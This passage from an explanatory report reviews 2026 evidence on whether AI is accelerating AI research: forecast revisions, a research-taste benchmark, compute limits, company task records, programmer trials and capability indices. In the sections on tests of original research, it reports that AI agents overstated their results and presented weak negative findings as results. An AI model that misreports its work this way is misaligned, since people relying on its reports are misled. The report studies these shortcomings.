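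*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model closer to Newman's original argument. In it, better technology makes AI researchers more productive and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If that share shrinks too slowly, the remaining human tasks become the limit. Newman's objection then depends less on whether such tasks exist than on how quickly they disappear. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over chips.

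### How the forecasters revised their model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the old model.

About two of those years come from smaller speedups before the full automation of coding. The old timelines model did not properly account for software research getting harder as it advances. It also overestimated the speedup from the AIs that precede the SC, partly because of a bug. Another year comes from modeling experiment compute, since the old model treated labor as the only input to software progress. The remaining two come from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and from new estimates of the trend in AI's coding ability.

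The new model also predicts a slower takeoff, mainly because it uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In AI 2027, each doubling of the multiplier after full automation took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. The model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

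The forecasters were correcting their own model, not adopting Newman's argument. The five-year change affects the period before the SC, while Newman had mainly criticized the multipliers that follow it. The year attributed to experiment compute is closest to his objection, but it reflects a limit that Greenblatt had already accepted. The team still disagreed with Newman about leftover tasks. Its model lets AI eventually automate all coding, because the team thought it unrealistic that humans would always remain better at some important part of it. Lifland set his own dates later than the model's, partly because the model omits possible data shortages, which Newman had also worried about.

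The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again in April 2026, after looking at new results on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how quickly this length doubles from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought full automation of coding would require, from three years to one. These changes moved both forecasters' median dates for that milestone about a year and a half earlier.

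In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly. It added two ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and both gave dates similar to those from its existing method. The team also judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. Its forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

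The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely because the team added the time needed to train a new AI with software improvements. The model had previously assumed that these improvements took effect at once. One forecaster also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would force some steps to happen in order and stretch takeoff to at least six months. He reasoned that real AI R&D has more steps and interacting stages than the model. This is close to Newman's point about overlooked details, although Newman had a far longer delay in mind.

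### A first measurement of research taste

The slower takeoff in the new model depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and a benchmark published in October 2026 measured part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so an AI that matches an expert's result with half the compute has twice the expert's taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts was the human baseline. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

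Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate after full automation rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

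This is better evidence than a poll would be that AI can make up for scarce compute, but the problems were small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Ignoring how much compute was used, the quality of the final results was still doubling only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, nor did any of the human ones. The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. If AI's taste in problems improves more slowly, the 88% is too high.

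### The compute shortage

In May 2026, Newman returned to computing power in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on his blog, Second Thoughts. The world's installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, but demand was growing faster because AI agents can work for hours on a single request. Rental prices for four-year-old H100s were rising sharply after falling for years. Newman also cited a common expectation that AI would use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, after which computing capacity could no longer grow so fast.

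He thought the shortage might slow progress in AI but would not stop it, since new factories were on the way and better algorithms kept getting more out of each chip. He also wrote that AI seemed to be starting to accelerate its own development that year. In 2025 he had doubted that research could speed up greatly while compute stayed roughly fixed, and he did not withdraw that doubt in the essay.

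Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

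The training figure of 10^26 operations weakens the argument that near-frontier experiments need too much computing power to run in large numbers. By a rough calculation, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 8,000 years to perform that many operations. The ten million H100s of Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary NormalCorp could therefore complete more than 1,000 such runs in a year, if they did nothing else.

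Algorithms were important, but researchers might not have found them with fewer chips. Kaplan's figure covers only the training of finished models and leaves out the experiments that led to them. The supply of chips also grew rapidly throughout those years, so we can't tell from that period how fast algorithms would have improved if experiment compute had stayed fixed, which is the scenario AI 2027's critics have in mind.

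## Trials and company records: how much faster is AI research now?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published records of how their own researchers use AI, and outside groups had run tests. This evidence helps us estimate how much AI speeds up research today, compared with the multiplier of 5 that AI 2027 gives a superhuman coder (SC), and whether the slow parts of the job are shrinking. We can't yet measure the multiplier of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because nobody has one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

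### OpenAI's task records

Newman wanted a profile of how much AI speeds up each task in AI R&D, but knew of no serious attempt to list the tasks. Epoch AI has since made a list, whose first version has more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Each task is rated from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used the list to sort its coding agents' output. The agents were doing more work in every category than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their work.

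A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), comes closest to Newman's profile. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

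These rates are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method in November and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% could therefore come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

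Even exact success rates wouldn't be enough to calculate a progress multiplier, which also depends on each task's share of the work. Suppose monitoring takes 40% of researchers' time and serving code takes 10%, agents succeed at OpenAI's measured rates, and nothing else changes. If successes take people no time and failures waste none, agents save 34% of the working time and the work goes 1.5 times faster. If the two shares are swapped, the same success rates save 18% of the time and the work goes 1.2 times faster.

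Anthropic has an index that weights tasks by human working time. Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the index come from Claude itself. If that 26% took people no time, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of 1.35 times. The real gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people must still supervise it.

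A 25x speedup would require AI to take over at least 96% of the original working time. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the kind of spread that Newman said would count against his objections. But his argument is mostly about the last few percent, and neither company's figures show how quickly AI will take those over. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

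### Tests of original research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set models a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

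In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional credit for chips to write its own paper on each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

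The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to those the humans had chosen. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. The human graders scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new run failed in nearly all the same ways.

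Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Still, an SAR would by definition do well on both this test and Epoch AI's, so the models of mid-2026 were not close to being SARs.

The tests show much less about how far the same models speed up human researchers. An AI that did all of a company's coding and none of its thinking would fail both tests, but AI 2027 would still give it a multiplier of about 5. Both sides of the dispute expected AI to master coding before research taste, so the pattern of good engineering and poor judgment fits either view. They disagree about how long the gap will last, and finding out would take repeated tests. Jaffe and Sherburn measured rapid improvement in AI's research taste, which suggests a short gap, but in most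 of their tests they told the AI how its work would be scored.

### METR's trials with programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR chose at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

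The AI tools in that trial are nearly two years old, so its result is no longer evidence of how much AI helps today. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, and even whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

METR (2026) reported newer data the following February. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. The experiment had also become harder to run because many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back tasks they wanted to use it for. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thought the true speedup was likely larger.

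This problem will get worse as AI improves, since even fewer people will agree to work without it. Trials like these also time individual tasks, so they can't detect gains that come from reorganizing a whole company, such as concentrating its compute on better experiments. AI 2027 attributes most of the SC's multiplier to gains of that kind, so even a perfect trial of programmers would not confirm or rule out a multiplier of 25.

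### What staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that Claude had increased their productivity by about 50% on average. In April 2026, staff who had used the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated a gain of about fourfold. METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

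Anthropic didn't claim that a fourfold gain for its staff had made its models improve four times faster, or even twice as fast. People argued over what such a gain would mean for overall progress. One argument was that people think of the tasks AI has sped up and overlook those that are still slow. Another was that companies shift work toward tasks that now take less effort, so their staff do much more of what was barely worth doing before.

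Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and AI makes the coding seven times faster but doesn't help with the rest. If asked about the speedup, the researcher may think only of coding and say seven. But the same 40 hours of work would still take almost 23 hours, so the overall speedup is only 1.75 times.

But the researcher still works 40 hours, not 23. If half of that time still goes to coding, the week now produces code that would have taken 140 hours without AI, plus 20 hours' worth of everything else. That adds up to four weeks of work, so "four times" is also an honest answer. The true gain is between 1.75 and 4 times, depending on how useful the extra code is. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff said they would otherwise have skipped 27% of the work they did with Claude, including exploratory projects and nice-to-have tools.

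Scarce compute reduces the effect on progress further. In the economists' formula, with equal weights on compute and labor and ρ at −0.2, four times the labor makes software progress 1.9 times faster, and 1.75 times the labor makes it 1.3 times faster.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the speedup from output instead of self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) noted that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the amount of code only up to a limit. For someone who used to spend half the week coding, that limit would be double the original amount. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that extra code can partly substitute for other work. If ρ between coding and other work is 0, for example, eight times the code with no more of anything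 else gives 2.8 times the research. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Readers pointed out that it also assumes people don't write code of little use. One reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, which is consistent with a shift toward work that takes little effort.

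In an OpenAI survey of 101 of its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, agents multiply the team's labor by about 1.7. The trade was hypothetical, but respondents had to compare AI with something whose value they know. We can't infer much about 25x from any of these estimates, because they all describe people who still do a large part of the work themselves.

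### Has progress itself sped up?

Better tools should eventually make models improve faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. The best score a year earlier was 153, so it had risen by about 21 points in a year, or 1.5 times the trend.

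For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and analyzing internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

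METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's models were improving about 1.6 times as fast as they would have without AI. That figure covers all progress, including from extra compute. If software accounts for half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, and AI help affects only that half, the multiplier on software would be about 2.2. Both numbers are well below the SC's multiplier of 5.

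The 80% is only a judgment, and a faster trend can have other causes. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived and agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same one-time gain from training models to reason, a year later. This would also explain why each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

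A single large model can also make a trend look steeper. Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount for Mythos, which would have brought forward gains it couldn't keep repeating. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data quite well. The acceleration could therefore be real but smaller than 1.9 times.

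Data from OpenAI appear to show a larger speedup. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. But the earlier rate was very low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little by this measure, even though they came out almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

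The sevenfold change in loss is not a progress multiplier of 7, since human work could also explain much of it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw recalled that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's capability scores also show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

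Benchmark scores can also improve faster than performance on useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

Despite these problems, a capability index would be unlikely to miss a multiplier as large as 25. Even if software accounts for only half of progress, making that half 25 times faster would make overall progress 13 times faster, and the frontier would gain as many points in about four weeks as it would in a year on the old trend.
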